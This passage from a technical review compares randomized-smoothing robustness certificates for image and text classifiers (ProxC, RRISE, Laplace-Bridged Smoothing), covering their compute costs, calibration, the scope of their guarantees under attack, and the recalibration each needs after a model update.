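Adaptive sampling delays break-even. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report break-even at about 210,000 and 180,000 queries against two adaptive methods. These figures match looser settings than those in their accuracy comparison. With the stricter settings, which used 5,883 and 7,281 copies per image, their formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000 queries. Break-even may come much later for a user who only needs to check a fixed radius. It would take almost a million queries at the 531 copies per decision that Voráček measured in one experiment.

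### Limiting wrong approvals

ProxC solves a simpler problem than RRISE does. It checks whether the prediction is safe within a radius r chosen in advance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that takes little compute, called a proxy. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs f, and approves the prediction if f's confidence in the predicted class is above a threshold λ. It needs no surrogate or training.

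The method sets λ by conformal risk control, which limits the average rate of a chosen kind of error instead of finding an offset. Here the error is approving an input whose prediction an attacker has changed. For a limit of α, the calibration works as follows:

1. Run ordinary smoothing on n unlabelled images and record which of them it certifies at radius r.
2. Add noise once to each image and record f's confidence in the predicted class.
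3. Count how many uncertified images have a confidence above λ. Choose the lowest λ for which this count plus one, divided by n + 1, is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

Only uncertified images count because no perturbation of length r can change the prediction on a certified one. The count overestimates the number of vulnerable images, since many uncertified images are also safe.

The stricter limit in step 3 makes the guarantee hold under attack. The proxy's approval depends on fresh noise, so the probability of approval is a smoothed quantity, and the bound behind the radius theorem applies to it. A perturbation of length r can raise this probability from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the limit for unaltered images is 2.7%, because an attack can raise a probability of 2.7% to at most 5%. Individual images may start above 2.7%, but the bound is concave in p, so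 the average over images cannot exceed 5% under attack if it is at most 2.7% without one.

In this example, at most 12 of the 500 calibration images may pass the threshold without being certified. At r = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.41%, and the proxy can approve images only if the calibration set has at least 244.

The table compares ProxC with smoothing on ImageNet, for a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. Each percentage is the share of images certified, including those whose predicted class is wrong.

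| Radius | Smoothing, 2,000 runs | ProxC, 51 runs | Average runs with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 46.3 | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 1,512 |

ProxC uses 50 of its 51 runs for a majority vote that determines the class and the remaining run for the proxy. If only correct predictions count, the shares at r = 0.14 are 48.5% for ProxC and 56.1% for smoothing. The largest LipNeXt, a Lipschitz-bounded network designed by Hu and colleagues, reaches 41.2% at that radius with a single run, and its guarantee is deterministic for every certified image.

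In the fallback version, the system runs the full smoothing certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. At r = 0.14 it certified 72.35% of images, 2.29 percentage points more than smoothing alone. The extra images are those that the proxy approved but smoothing would not have certified. The fallback therefore restores the number of certificates but not the pointwise guarantee. The reported figure of 829 runs assumes that the proxy rejects 39.9% of images. A proxy that approves 56.1% rejects 43.9%, which would require about 907 runs.

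The speedups also assume that smoothing uses a fixed sample size. At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an image needs a p_A of only 0.61. If f returns the same class on every copy, 14 copies are enough for a pointwise certificate at α = 0.001. With the 50-copy vote, that makes 64 runs, compared with 51 for ProxC's weaker guarantee. Images near the threshold need many more copies, so ProxC could still need fewer runs on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave combining ProxC with early stopping to future work.

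More sampling during calibration helps at larger radii. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can bound an attack's effect on each image separately. With a vision transformer at r = 0.5, this raised the share of images certified from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for smoothing. At r = 0.75, it certified 38.9%, while the ordinary version failed to calibrate.

ProxC also works with other kinds of noise and other limits on the attacker. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on a language model that sorts news articles by topic, using noise that deletes random words or parts of words. Against an attacker who inserts one word or part of a word, ProxC certified 70.7% of articles, compared with 89.3% for the full certificate. Against five insertions, ProxC certified 4.5% and the full certificate 14.6%.

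### How errors concentrate

Error rates can differ widely between groups even when a limit holds on average. For CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that 6% of approved images lacked a smoothing certificate overall, but the share was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. Approvals just above the threshold were also less reliable. For confidences between 0.66 and 0.88, about 10% to 11% of images were wrongly approved, compared with 0.1% in the most confident tenth.

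A separate threshold for each class would even out some of these differences between classes, but each class would need enough calibration images of its own. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so with an unlucky set the error rate can stay above α until someone recalibrates. In one experiment at r = 0, the measured error rate was 5.8%, above the 5% limit.

### Replacing noisy runs with a linear model

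Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin et al., April 2026) estimates p_A without running f on noisy copies of the image. It calculates how the network's features change with small changes to the image and assumes the same rate holds for larger changes. Under this linear approximation, Gaussian noise in the image produces Gaussian noise in the class scores.

The method converts these scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. The conversion ignores correlations between the scores of different classes. The method then draws many sets of probabilities, counts how often the top class has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the count. This sampling is fast because it doesn't involve the network.

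The resulting interval covers only the sampling error in the Dirichlet draws, not the difference between the approximation and f's real behaviour under noise. More draws estimate the approximate value more precisely but don't reduce that difference. The method also adds uncertainty about the last layer's weights to the scores, although these weights are fixed in the real smoothed classifier.

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the certificates, but the linear step assumes small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28. In the earlier comparison for a network trained without noise, the approximation certified 81.1% of images and sampling certified 0.8%, which implies that the approximation overestimated p_A on about 80% of the images. Any valid bound on the approximation error would have to be large in that setting.

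RRISE's calibration step could in principle fix this, because it works with any estimate of p_A. It would compare the approximation with real samples on held-out images and subtract the resulting δ. For the network above, δ would probably be so large that few or no certificates remained, but the calibrated approximation might be useful at low noise levels.

### What each guarantee covers

A deployed system receives whatever image the attacker sends, so a certificate should also hold when the input has already been altered. Ordinary smoothing meets this requirement. If it certifies a radius R around the received image and the attacker moved the original by less than R, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same prediction.

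RRISE's guarantee does not cover an attacker's image, because its proof requires the new image to come from the same source as the calibration images. The surrogate takes the image without noise as input, so nothing limits how much a small perturbation can raise q_A. Park and colleagues discuss changes in the input distribution but not this attack.

RRISE's certificate also describes g, whereas the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. The two agree at the certified image, within the marginal failure level. If an attacker moves the image inside the certified ball, g's prediction stays the same but the surrogate's may change. The certificate therefore measures g's robustness around a trusted image but doesn't protect a system that answers with the surrogate.

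ProxC covers inputs altered by a perturbation of length at most r, with the same marginal limit. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average rate of wrong approvals was at most 1.9%. The attacker may know the model and the method but must not know the fresh noise.

ProxC's proof treats the predicted class as the exact answer of g, but the system takes a plain majority vote over 50 noisy copies, without PREDICT's significance test. Suppose that under attack, the classifier assigns 52% of noisy copies to the top class and the rest to one other class. A vote of 50 then picks the other class roughly 40% of the time, even though g's prediction has not changed. The 5% limit does not include such errors. Using PREDICT would address them, but would lead to more abstentions or require more runs.

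A one-run version, ProxC-A, takes both the class and the approval from the same noisy copy. Its guarantee applies to this randomized prediction, so it does not certify g.

| Method | Type of guarantee | Valid if the input is already altered | Classifier covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with CERTIFY | pointwise | yes | g |
| Uncalibrated surrogate | none | no | – |
| RRISE | marginal | no | g, not the surrogate under attack |
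| ProxC | marginal | yes, up to r | g, apart from errors in the vote |
| ProxC-A | marginal | yes, up to r | f on one noisy copy |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | covers the approximation only | no | the approximation |

### What a model update requires

Park and colleagues designed RRISE for a fixed base classifier, and neither they nor Zargarbashi and colleagues test what happens when f changes. Each method's proof implies which steps need to be redone.

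For RRISE, δ measures the surrogate's error relative to f, so it does not apply to an updated classifier f′. Repeating the whole procedure for CIFAR-10 would take another 500 million runs for the training targets, then training and calibration. But a valid guarantee requires only the calibration, because the proof allows any surrogate. The program can keep the old surrogate if it samples f′ on the calibration images and computes a new δ. With 1,000 images and 10,000 copies of each, that takes 10 million runs. If f′ behaves much like f, δ should rise only slightly. A large rise would indicate that the surrogate needs retraining.

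Incremental certification could further reduce the computation needed for recalibration. The program would run f′ on 1,000 stored copies of each calibration image, bound the disagreement probability ζ, and subtract that bound from the stored lower bound for the surrogate's class. If the two models never disagreed, this would add about 0.007 to each difference and reduce the work to 1 million runs. The error probability β would have to include the chance that the bound on ζ fails.

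Bhardwaj and colleagues do not calibrate their surrogate. The program would abstain if the surrogate's top class no longer matched the one f′ returns on the 100 noisy copies, but it would not detect errors in the surrogate's probabilities. Avoiding this would require collecting the counts and retraining the surrogate after every update.

When the model changes, ProxC needs a new λ and new smoothing certificates for its calibration images. With 500 images and 2,000 runs each, the certificates take about 1 million runs. The standalone version saves that many runs after roughly 500 queries. Adaptive sampling or stored results for f could also reduce the number of calibration runs. ProxC-A needs only two runs per calibration image, one with noise and one without.

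Laplace-Bridged Smoothing has no targets or calibration to repeat for f′. It already recalculates the linear approximation for each image, but its estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights comes from the training data and would have to be updated. The method would then run on f′, but it would give no warning if the linear approximation fit the new model less well.
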